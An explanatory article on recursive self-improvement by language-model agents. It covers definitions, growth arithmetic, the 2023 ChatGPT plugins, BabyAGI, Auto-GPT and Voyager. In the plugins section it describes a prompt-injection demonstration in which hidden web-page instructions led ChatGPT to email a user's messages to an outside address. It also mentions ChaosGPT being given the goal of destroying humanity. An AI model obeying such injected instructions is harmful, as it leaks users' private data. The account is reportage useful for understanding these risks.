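# Recursive self-improvement by AI systems with tools and plugins, and whether it could lead to AGI

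## Language models with tools, and what counts as recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to an AI system make it better at producing further improvements. The idea dates from the 1960s, decades before anyone could build a system to test it. It became a practical question in 2023, when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside programs through plugins, and some people argued that a language model with the right tools could keep improving itself until it became artificial general intelligence (AGI). Research on the subject has since grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers posted between 2024 and the middle of 2026, 74% of them from 2026.

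Much of the disagreement about these loops is over which parts of itself a system can change and how to tell whether a change helped.

### How a language model uses a tool

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to predict how a sequence continues. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network scores the possible next tokens based on the text so far, a selection rule picks one, and that token is added to the text before the next step. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine these scores. A model is frozen if its weights do not change after training. Most models in everyday use are frozen.

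Such a network takes in text and puts out text. To do anything else, it needs a tool, which is any outside program it can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a file editor. The developer describes the available tools, and the format for calling them, in text placed before the user's request. Suppose the user wants to know how many days lie between two dates. The model writes a short program in the agreed format instead of guessing. Software around the model detects that format in the output, runs the program and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then continues predicting from the text, which now includes the right number. Using the tool does not change the model's weights. A plugin is a packaged tool with a standard interface, so developers don't have to write new connecting software for every tool.

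The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The control logic turns a single answer into a loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a typical controller program, which builds a prompt, gets a candidate answer from the model, runs tests on it, and either returns it or tries again. An agent is a model and a scaffold running in a loop of acting and reading the results.

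A scaffold consists of ordinary files, some in English and some in code. A model that can write code and call a file editor can therefore rewrite its own scaffold, and the next run will use the new version. This is the main reason tools matter to the argument about self-improvement. The weights are also stored in a file, but they are harder to improve because a useful change normally takes a training run, with suitable data and a lot of computing power (compute).

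Whether a system has improved itself also depends on what counts as the system. Sunehag notes that when people say a model knows something, they sometimes mean the trained weights and sometimes the whole workflow. Talk of improvement is ambiguous in the same way. If an agent writes itself a better prompt, the agent has improved but the model inside it has not changed. A better answer also does not always mean a better agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the case in which an agent only revises its answer to the current task. The improvement persists only if the revision also changes the weights or some reusable part of the scaffold. Letting an unchanged agent run for longer can likewise produce a better answer without improving the agent.

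### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's seed AI

The classic statement of recursive self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

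The first step is hard to fault, but the word "unquestionably" is easier to dispute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out two ways the explosion could fail even if the machine exists. Better designs may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Or the process may run short of something that intelligence does not supply, such as compute for experiments.

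Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". He used it to describe "seed AI", an AI built to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. A seed AI would improve the system that makes the improvements. In a process like human science, by contrast, a growing store of knowledge makes new discoveries easier, but the brains that make them stay much the same. Yudkowsky expected true recursion to appear only after the system had acquired significant general intelligence. In the plugin argument of 2023, the self-improvement loop comes first and produces general intelligence.

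### Three meanings now in use

By 2026 the phrase "recursive self-improvement" had spread so widely that it no longer had a single meaning. Economists at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguish three current meanings.

The loosest definition covers any case where a model's capabilities help to make better models. METR attributes this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and writers on the forum LessWrong. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explicitly includes situations where people still do almost all of the work. By this definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, because engineers use current models to write code for the next ones. But a definition this broad rules out little. Cunningham and colleagues object that almost any technology in human history has contributed to its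 own improvement.

According to METR, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term more strictly, only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, in which the yearly percentage gain rises instead of staying constant. Cunningham and colleagues prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme, where capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

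The remaining meaning concerns who does the work. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, apply the term to a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". But according to Cunningham's list, Clark a little later called this the "maximalist" version and also described a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI companies.

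Speed and autonomy can vary independently. A company with no human researchers could still see each new model take longer than the one before, while progress could accelerate at a company whose staff choose every research direction, if its AI systems made everything else fast enough. The loop can also involve more than a single program editing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one spread across AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, and adds that a growing share of work done by AI does not by itself show a sustained process of improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that fits these mixed cases well, in which gains in a system become a stronger capacity to produce subsequent gains. This definition requires more than feedback alone, and leaves the speed and the number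 of people involved to be determined in each case.

### What AGI means, and what checkable results can show

AGI usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Sunehag defines it as the ability to perform all economically valuable human cognitive work. Writers disagree about how broad and how advanced the ability must be, and many use related terms with their own thresholds. Cunningham's list includes the analyst Holden Karnofsky's "PASTA", which covers only the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The philosopher David Chalmers's "AI+" is AI above human level, and the forecast *AI 2027* defines superintelligence as being much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A system that could do essentially all the work of advancing science and technology, but could not run a school, would meet Karnofsky's definition and not Sunehag's.

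AI systems have meanwhile produced results that would make a mathematician famous, but these do not settle whether AGI has arrived. According to Sunehag, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents working for 88 hours had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

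One reason is how the models gained their ability. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a training method that uses a program to check the model's final answer and reinforces whatever kind of text led to a correct one. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check them. Much intellectual work, such as choosing which question deserves a year's study, has no such checker. Salvaggio reports an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the research questions behind papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but withheld the papers. Human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognising that an approach had failed.

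That is a single experiment on models from one summer, so it is a poor guide to later ones, but it shows that the two kinds of ability don't always go together. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their economic models by distinguishing narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter across the economy. A self-improvement loop could raise narrow capabilities for years while broad ones remain well short of AGI. The proof about fluid flow is strong evidence about AI's ability in one demanding part of human intellectual work, but it doesn't settle whether AI can do the rest.

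### A loop that runs and a loop that grows

A self-improving loop is relatively easy to write. Given enough machine time, a competent programmer in the 1970s could have written a program that generates other programs, tests them on some task, changes them at random and keeps the versions that score better. Applying the search program to itself takes little extra work. Each version is scored by how quickly it finds better programs for a set of tasks, including the task of improving the search program. By the 1990s, a good computer science student could have run this at home. Such a program works on itself in a closed loop, but none has grown into anything remarkable.

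EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, went further by storing its own problem-solving rules as code that it could generate, modify and test. Ren and colleagues, drawing on a 1987 critique by Jürgen Schmidhuber, note that its practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the outputs and pruned unproductive rules by hand, work that the program could not do itself.

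Liu and colleagues give a notation that makes the difference visible. In slightly simplified form,

X(n+1) = I(n) applied to X(n), given F(n)

where X(n) is whatever the loop is changing at round n, F(n) is the feedback from that round, and I(n) is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In most systems X gets better and I stays the same. The agent solves more tasks, and the procedure that upgrades it is no better at upgrading. For the improvement to be recursive, I itself has to get better, either because the loop edits it directly or because I is partly made of X, as when a coding agent writes the next version of a coding agent.

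Chen and colleagues make a related distinction between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, which scores each proposed change. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it, with no fixed external evaluator. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, mostly with an automatic signal guiding the changes and people auditing the outcome. Loops that run with no human review are rare throughout their sample, and rarest among systems that carry out AI research themselves. Of these unreviewed loops, Chen and colleagues consider the most consequential to be those that rewrite their own definition of "better". The survey includes work inside the leading AI companies only when they choose to publish it,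 so it may miss some of the most interesting evidence.

How much a loop can improve a system depends heavily on whether each gain helps produce the next. Suppose the first round raises a score by 10 points, and every later gain is k times the one before it.

| k | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 65 |
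| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 12.1 | 23.6 | 159 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 14.4 | 51.6 | 260 |

When k is below 1, the total gain approaches a ceiling of 10 / (1 − k) points. If k is 0.5, the ceiling is 20 points, and the first round delivers half of that. If k is exactly 1, the system gains 10 points every round indefinitely. If k is 1.2, each round's gain is 20% larger than the last, and the tenth round adds about 52 points.

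After three rounds, the totals in the 0.9 and 1.1 rows are about 27 and 33 points, a gap that ordinary benchmark noise could hide. Yet the 0.9 loop will stall at 100 points, while the 1.1 loop will never stop growing.

The letter k comes from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, describes the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. It went critical with k at 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have levelled off. Yudkowsky says the comparison with software is limited because every fission is alike, whereas nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each round needs a new idea, so there is no reason to expect k to stay constant.

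If k stays constant above 1 and the rounds are equally long, growth is exponential. Faster-than-exponential growth requires k to rise or the rounds to get shorter. The unit of measurement also matters. If each point already represents a doubling, for instance of the length of task an agent can finish, then a steady gain of 10 points a round is exponential growth. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, gains have to shrink near the top, even if the system is still improving as fast as before.

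### Five questions to ask of each case

Chen and colleagues cite two theoretical arguments about when a loop can keep going. In a position paper, Tom Schaul argued that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough and its capacity is large enough. The paper by Chen and colleagues contrasts this with an impossibility result by Hector Zenil, which holds that language models that train on their own output cannot improve without bound unless useful signal keeps arriving from outside or the system gains a different, symbolic way of building models. Neither argument provides a value of k for any real system. Estimating k requires looking at what people have built, and five questions cover most of what matters.

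1. What can the loop change? The candidates run from a list of tasks, through tools and scaffold code, to the weights and the research process that produces the next model. If the weakness lies in the model's judgement, a loop that can edit only prompts may work around it for a while and then run out of room.

2. What scores the change? It may be a test suite, a benchmark, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues rank these signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the ranking. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% of them relied on a closed target that a machine can check. Those are the cases where a loop has the best chance, so success there says less about work that is harder to mark.

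3. Does a gain help find the next one? *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats this as the defining question: whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A better score on the original task is no answer. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), on robots and other machines that act in the world, sets out a direct test. Give the old improver and the new one the same fresh failures and the same budget, and see which produces the better repairs. A further control keeps the original improver in place while everything else in the system improves.

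4. What happened over many rounds? Two or three good rounds cannot tell a k of 0.9 from a k of 1.1. Long runs also bring out damage that short ones miss, because, as Liu and colleagues warn, later modifications can degrade abilities that earlier ones had added.

5. What had to come from outside? People may choose the goal, repair a broken run or throw out bad results, as EURISKO's user did. Extra compute can have a similar effect. Sunehag observes that progress can speed up on the calendar while each comparable improvement costs more work, simply because more people and machines are working on it. The easiest outside help to overlook is a better model. If developers swap a stronger one into the scaffold halfway through, the score will jump, and the credit for that jump belongs to whoever trained the model.

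## ChatGPT plugins and Auto-GPT: the 2023 proposal and its first test

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, nine days after it released GPT-4, its strongest model at the time. By the end of the month, two developers had written BabyAGI and Auto-GPT, programs that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it set its own tasks and worked through them without a person typing each request. These programs were the first public test of the self-improvement argument. In normal use, they could change only their task lists and stored notes, because the model and the code around it stayed fixed.

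### What the plugins could do

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced twelve plugins from outside companies. These let ChatGPT look up flights on Expedia or Kayak, do exact mathematics through Wolfram, and operate other software through Zapier, a service that links thousands of applications. OpenAI ran two more plugins itself, a web browser and a Python interpreter, and published the code for another that searched a user's own documents.

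To make a plugin, a developer wrote a short file containing one description for people, another for the model, and a link to a list of the commands the plugin accepted. Users chose which plugins to switch on at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT then gave the model the descriptions of those plugins.

OpenAI restricted its own tools. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the interpreter had no internet access and only temporary disk space. OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or carry out prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. The safeguards did not prevent all of this. Willison (2023) recorded a demonstration from May of that year in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger put hidden instructions on a web page. When ChatGPT read the page through one plugin, it fetched the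 user's latest email through a second and sent the contents to an outside address. Plugins could evidently combine in ways nobody had planned, although this combination leaked data and did not produce a more capable agent.

Developers could already do much of this without plugins. OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, which lets other programs send text to a model and receive the reply. Anyone who could write Python could call the model, run its output and send the result back, as many times as they could afford. Plugins made such connections easier and available to far more people.

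### From plugins to a feedback loop

Soon after the announcement, some people who worried about AI risk treated it as a point of no return. They granted that GPT-4 could not destroy civilisation, but expected companies to build language models into everything until switching them off became too expensive. They warned that the next few versions of the model, with the right feedback loop through some combination of plugins, might then be enough to produce an agent capable of catastrophe.

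That version of the argument doesn't specify which plugins would form the loop, what would pass between them, or why each cycle would make the agent more capable. Connecting a flight search to a calculator, for example, would help an agent price a holiday but give it no way to improve itself.

A much fuller version followed in April, after people had seen BabyAGI and Auto-GPT. It compared a language model on its own to a person who has to answer every question in one go, and listed what a loop could add. Self-prompting lets the model break a goal into subtasks, work on each and check progress. Tools give it information and abilities it lacks. A store of past results works as memory, because the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Reflection lets it learn from failure. In the Reflexion method, for example, the model writes a note about why an attempt failed and reads it before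 trying again.

These additions should strengthen one another. A better plan leads to the right tool, the tool's output shows whether the plan is working, reflection turns a failure into advice, and memory keeps that advice for the next attempt. The argument also relied on how easy such programs had been to build. BabyAGI reportedly took about three days to make, and GPT-4 wrote the code. The argument's supporters admitted that the existing programs were limited and made many mistakes, but they predicted that thousands of hobbyists and start-ups would improve on BabyAGI and that the internet would be full of such agents within a year.

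The forecast was reasonable, but planning, tools, memory and reflection could help one another and raise an agent's performance considerably, only for it to level off. For the gains to keep growing, the agent would have to use its new ability to build a better loop, and in the April argument people do most of that building. The closest example of real recursion was GPT-4's work on BabyAGI's code, which a person had requested.

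### How the programs worked

*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) traces the origins of Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small Edinburgh company called Significant Gravitas, released Auto-GPT on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist who had been trying to automate a start-up company, created BabyAGI. He told Fast Company Middle East that he had copied his own working day, in which he takes the first item on his list, adds new items as they come up, and reorders the list at night.

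The published version of BabyAGI had 105 lines of code, and it ran as follows.

1. The user writes an objective and a first task, such as making a to-do list.
2. The program sends the first task to the model, along with the objective and any earlier results that look relevant.
3. It stores the model's reply in a database that it can search by similarity of meaning.
4. A second prompt shows the model the objective, the latest result and the remaining tasks, and asks for new tasks.
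5. A third prompt asks the model to put the list in order. The program then returns to step 2.

The loop had no stopping step. In the notation introduced earlier, X is the task list and the stored results, and the improver I is a frozen model with three fixed prompts, so running the loop longer would not change I.

Nakajima's first version also took no actions. The model answered each task in text, and that text became the result. LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a guide to a later version, includes an example without tools, in which the program lists tasks but gets no concrete results when it tries to carry them out. A model asked to look up a price without a search tool may make one up. Auto-GPT, by contrast, could search the web, read and write files, and run code. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* described the program as chaining together the model's "thoughts" to achieve whatever goal the user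 set.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose someone asks BabyAGI, fitted with a search tool, which of Lisbon's five largest museums has the cheapest adult ticket. Its first pass produces a sensible task list: find the five largest museums, look up each price, and compare them. The second pass runs a search, and the top result is an article about the five most popular museums. The model copies the names, the program stores them under "five largest museums", and nothing in the database shows that they came from an article about popularity.

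The next few passes look up prices. One museum's website lists the student price first, so the program records that one in its notes. The second prompt, which generates new tasks after every result, has added "research the history of each museum" and "write a guide for visitors". After a dozen passes, the program might confidently recommend a museum based on the wrong list and a student price, or it might still be writing the guide.

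No single step here is very bad, but the task needs all of them to be right. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that 20 steps all succeed | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 7 |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 |

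*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, a small gain in single-step accuracy lets an agent manage much longer tasks. With an improvement from 95% to 99%, it can manage tasks about five times as long.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never corrects a mistake. If an agent with 95% reliability per step catches and repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. In the April argument, reflection was meant to provide this kind of correction.

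Assuming that every step is equally reliable probably overestimates how well the programs of 2023 could do. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) links their failures to research by Stephane Ross and Drew Bagnell on a neural network that learned a kart-racing game by imitating Ross. He drove well, so the network saw few examples of a kart near the edge of the track. Once it drifted a little, it was in a situation it had rarely seen and was more likely to err again, until it drove off the track. A language model trained mainly to imitate human writing has a similar problem, because people publish finished articles and working code far more often than records of tasks that went wrong partway through. After the first mistake, the chance of getting the next step right may therefore be well below 95%.

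### What they achieved

Users posted many successes. According to Kahn, people used the programs to find sales prospects, prepare for podcasts, and write, test and debug software. These were mostly demonstrations that users had chosen to share, so they are weak evidence of how often the programs worked.

Early accounts consistently described agents getting stuck. An early reviewer quoted by Understanding AI found that BabyAGI kept changing the first task on its list instead of moving on to the second. In April 2023 Fast Company Middle East reported that agents "get confused" and could not tell that they were in a loop. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) identified the same fault in Auto-GPT two months later and proposed adding a second agent to supervise the first. Because every pass called OpenAI's API, a stuck program also cost money. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental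 bills were the most immediate risk.

Somebody also gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It produced material related to the goal but made no progress towards it. Another user, who had tried both programs, was surprised that they strayed off task even when writing blog posts from a list, which GPT-4 did well in ordinary chat. This user concluded that people chatting with a model constantly steer it back to the task, and that this had contributed more to the results than anyone noticed.

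More careful tests showed that such agents had some ability. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes GPT-4 agents that could operate Amazon's cloud service from a command line, divide a task into subtasks and recover from some errors, but also issued invalid commands. The researchers had a rule for ending a run when an agent kept repeating nearly the same command.

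The best numbers come from *GAIA* (2023), a benchmark whose questions have short, definite answers but take several steps to work out. One asks for the city where the Vietnamese specimens from a particular zoological paper ended up. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) gives these scores on the benchmark's private questions:

| | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
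| Auto-GPT, using GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.0% |

The private set has about 300 questions, so Auto-GPT's lead over plain GPT-4 comes to roughly three correct answers. Auto-GPT did better on the easiest questions and slightly worse on the next level, as one would expect if errors accumulate, but the numbers are too small to prove it. Plugins helped much more, but a person chose them to suit each question, and choosing the right tool is a good part of solving a problem.

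### The objection that wrappers cannot help

The strongest reply to the April argument was that whatever thinking GPT-4 does happens inside the network, in the calculations that produce each token. On this view, the English sentences in which Auto-GPT writes its plans are an output of those calculations, not the thinking itself, and there is no reason to expect the model to translate well between the two. A wrapper handles only the sentences, so it works with a much weaker kind of cognition.

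The next step in the objection is that if GPT-4 had general intelligence, it could have exploited the loop by working out how to put its internal reasoning into words and use them to think for longer. Even a crude wrapper would then have worked. Since it didn't, on this view the ability must be missing from the weights, and no improvement to the wrapper can add it because the weights are frozen.

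This suggests a simple test for new models, which is to run each one in a basic loop. If it fails, there is no need to worry about that model, because a marginally better loop will not transform it. The objector also argued, with less confidence, that if larger and larger models kept failing in the same way, that would be evidence that the whole approach was safe. He admitted that he would look foolish if a trick as simple as asking the model to think step by step made Auto-GPT take off.

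Others thought he was dismissing wrappers too quickly. One hobbyist who ran Dungeons & Dragons games with ChatGPT had found that the games were much more coherent when a second copy of the model selected which parts of the conversation to keep. Another suggestion, which deserved more attention than it got, was to train a model specifically for use in a loop, just as OpenAI had made GPT-3 much better at conversation by training it for chat.

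### What happened next

The plugins did not last long, for reasons that had little to do with this debate. By June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that they lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them in that form. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day but had not kept using any plugins from other companies. OpenAI blocked new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024 and ended the remaining ones on 9 April. It replaced plugins with customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI telling users that GPTs could do everything plugins had done. Browsing and data analysis later became standard parts of ChatGPT, so the end of the plugin store is not evidence that tools were useless to language models.

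BabyAGI and Auto-GPT faded even sooner. Understanding AI reports that most people had given up on them by the end of 2023. But in the second half of 2024, companies began releasing agents that could reliably finish long tasks, especially in programming. Their basic loop can be simpler than BabyAGI's because it doesn't need separate prompts for inventing and ranking tasks. The model reads everything so far, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has no more calls to make.

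The experience of StackBlitz, a software company, suggests that better models made the difference. Early in 2024 it tried to build a product that would write a complete application from a single request, but failed because the models' code was not accurate enough. Its developers tried again when new models came out in the middle of the year, and built a successful product called Bolt.new. StackBlitz had presumably learned something about scaffolds in between, but its chief executive credited the models.

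Those models owed much of their improvement to reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever led to a correct answer. Because the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, it gets practice at the situations that used to derail it. According to *AI in 2025*, people had been prompting models to reason step by step since early 2022, but extensive training to improve that reasoning appeared only in September 2024. Every wrapper could therefore use step-by-step prompting for more than two years before that training appeared.

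GAIA scores were much higher by 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran newer models in two general-purpose scaffolds, and the best combination, using Claude Opus 4, answered 65% of the questions. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, got about 50% in either scaffold, so longer reasoning can't explain the whole increase. The tests used the benchmark's public questions, whose answers may have appeared in the models' training data, and the scaffolds had also improved since 2023. Separating the scaffold's effect from the model's requires experiments that change the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. Still, a rise from 5% to between 50% and 65% is too large for a different set of questions to explain.

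Agents can still get stuck in endless loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of the code of 6,549 agent projects that found 68 confirmed cases where an agent could keep running indefinitely. Nearly all of them could run up API costs. The cases came from 47 projects, under 1% of the total, though a scanner will miss some. The fault is in the code around the model, where a developer has failed to set a working limit.

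### Which side was right

The objection has held up well for GPT-4. Thousands of people tried to build wrappers that would make it a dependable general agent, but the breakthrough came from changing the model's weights. A main advocate of the April argument accepted much of this around the end of 2024. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to work better without special training, and had not foreseen how badly agents would handle web pages before models could view them as images.

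The objection was less accurate about later models. Its author took Auto-GPT's failure as some evidence against the whole approach, yet language models that still produced text one token at a time later worked well in very basic loops. The author also seems to have underrated text as a medium for thought. OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024 trained to reason at length, is more likely to reach a correct answer the longer it reasons. If the words were only a by-product of thinking that happened elsewhere, writing more of them should not help so much. The April argument was right that text could serve as a medium for thought and that people would build agents by putting language models in loops with tools, but it was wrong to expect the loop to supply an ability that had to come from training.

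The March 2023 warning was about combining a few more versions of the model with the right feedback loop through plugins. Most of the progress since then came from better models. There was also a powerful feedback loop, but it used a model's attempts at problems to update its weights. This happened inside AI companies, whose staff chose the problems, built the checks and paid for the computing.

None of this tests the recursive part of the claim, because BabyAGI couldn't improve its own tools and Auto-GPT's users rarely asked it to improve its tools. Current products come closer to testing it. In 2026, OpenAI revived the word "plugin" for packages of instructions and app connections. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, the user describes a task to a tool called Plugin Creator, and ChatGPT builds a plugin for that task. The user is then supposed to test the plugin and check the results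 before sharing it.

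## Agents that write their own tools and skills

BabyAGI and Auto-GPT began every job with the tools their developers had given them. But an agent that can write code can also write tools, so one round of work can change what it can do in the next. The plugin argument lacked such a mechanism. Writing tools also helps with accumulating errors, because an agent that has saved a working 20-step routine as a single command no longer has to get all 20 steps right each time.

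"Skill" is a looser term than "tool". In 2023 researchers used it for saved programs. Since Anthropic introduced a standard format in October 2025, it has usually meant a folder of written instructions for a type of task, often with a few scripts.

### Voyager

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues describe an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamond. Voyager, which can't see the screen, plays by writing short programs that call ready-made commands, such as one for mining a block.

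In each cycle, GPT-4 receives a description of the agent's inventory, surroundings, and finished and failed tasks, then proposes a new task of suitable difficulty. It writes a program for the task, and the software runs it. Any error messages go into the next prompt. In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", the interpreter returned an error saying that no such item existed, and the next version made a wooden axe from acacia planks. GPT-4 is also prompted separately to judge from the game state whether the task is complete and, if it isn't, to suggest what to change. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

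If the program passes the check, the software adds it to a library with a short description. For each new task, the software searches these descriptions and gives GPT-4 the five programs that match most closely. GPT-4 can call any of them by name, so a program for making an iron pickaxe could use an existing one for smelting iron.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with several other agents, including a version of Auto-GPT that they adapted to Minecraft. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the others. The next table gives the number of rounds each agent took to reach each level of tool, averaged over three runs.

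| | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

The middle row matters most for self-improvement because it shows how Voyager performs without its skill library. Even then, it was about ten times as fast as Auto-GPT at the first two levels, so most of its early lead came from something other than the library. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items found by 93%, and removing the completion check cut it by 73%. Voyager also found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5. The library helped later in the run. Without it, progress tended to level off, as one would expect if later programs depend on earlier ones. But the evidence in the table is thin, amounting to eight rounds saved at the iron level and a single diamond tool.

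A second experiment isolates the library's effect better. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, Voyager finished every attempt, averaging about 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without it, Voyager averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt. Auto-GPT succeeded in none of its 12 attempts on its own and in four of 12 with the same library. The saved programs were evidently useful outside the runs that produced them.

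These results come from 2023 and a model that is now far behind, but the design is still used. Minecraft suits it unusually well because the game's recipes are nested, so a program for a late item almost has to contain the steps for earlier ones, and because the game shows immediately whether an item has been made. Most work has less clearly nested steps and less immediate feedback.

### Tools for a cheaper model, and tools for making tools

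A tool written by one model can also extend what another model can do. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 three solved examples of a type of problem and asked for a Python function that would solve any problem of that type. GPT-4 then tested the function on three more examples and packaged it with instructions for use. After that, GPT-3.5, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, only had to turn each new question into a call to the function.

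On a task of finding meeting times that suited everyone, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 19% to 100% when it used a function written by GPT-4. GPT-4's own accuracy rose from 56% to 100% with the function, because code compares time slots more reliably than a model reasoning in words. GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4 at making tools. On three of the six problem types, it failed in all five attempts, mostly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

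Cai and colleagues' method is a good way to save money on repetitive questions, but the tools it produces don't improve its tool-making. GPT-4 made each function separately, and the researchers left upgrading existing tools to future work.

*From Language Models to Practical Self-Improving Computer Agents* (Sheng, 2024) came closer to the plugin argument. Sheng gave a version of GPT-4 access to a Windows command line and asked it to write one program for viewing files and another for editing them. Later demonstrations added document retrieval and internet search. A file editor helps with writing further tools, so in the earlier notation it belongs partly to I, the improver.

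However, Sheng did much of the improving by deciding which tools the agent should make and specifying the editor's functions in detail, down to how it should treat line breaks. Sheng also warned that the three case studies might be "cherry-picked" and were not rigorous experiments. They show that GPT-4 could write such tools on request, but they don't measure how much the early tools helped with the later ones.

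### Libraries that nobody borrows from

A system can improve as its library grows without the library causing the improvement. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems that solve mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas, small proved results that could serve in later proofs, and TroVE saves Python functions. Both had been reported to improve accuracy, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that the systems almost never reused anything they had saved. The gains seemed to come mainly from correcting failed attempts and from comparing several answers to the same question, neither of which needs a library.

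*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examined 189 of LEGO-Prover's successful proofs and found only one case in which a saved lemma's name reappeared. It was in a faulty step, which a hand-written correction routine replaced before the proof was finished. The lemmas were too specific to their original problems to be reused. A long list of saved tools therefore doesn't show that the tools help until someone removes them and measures the effect, as the Voyager team did.

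### Skills written by agents and skills written by people

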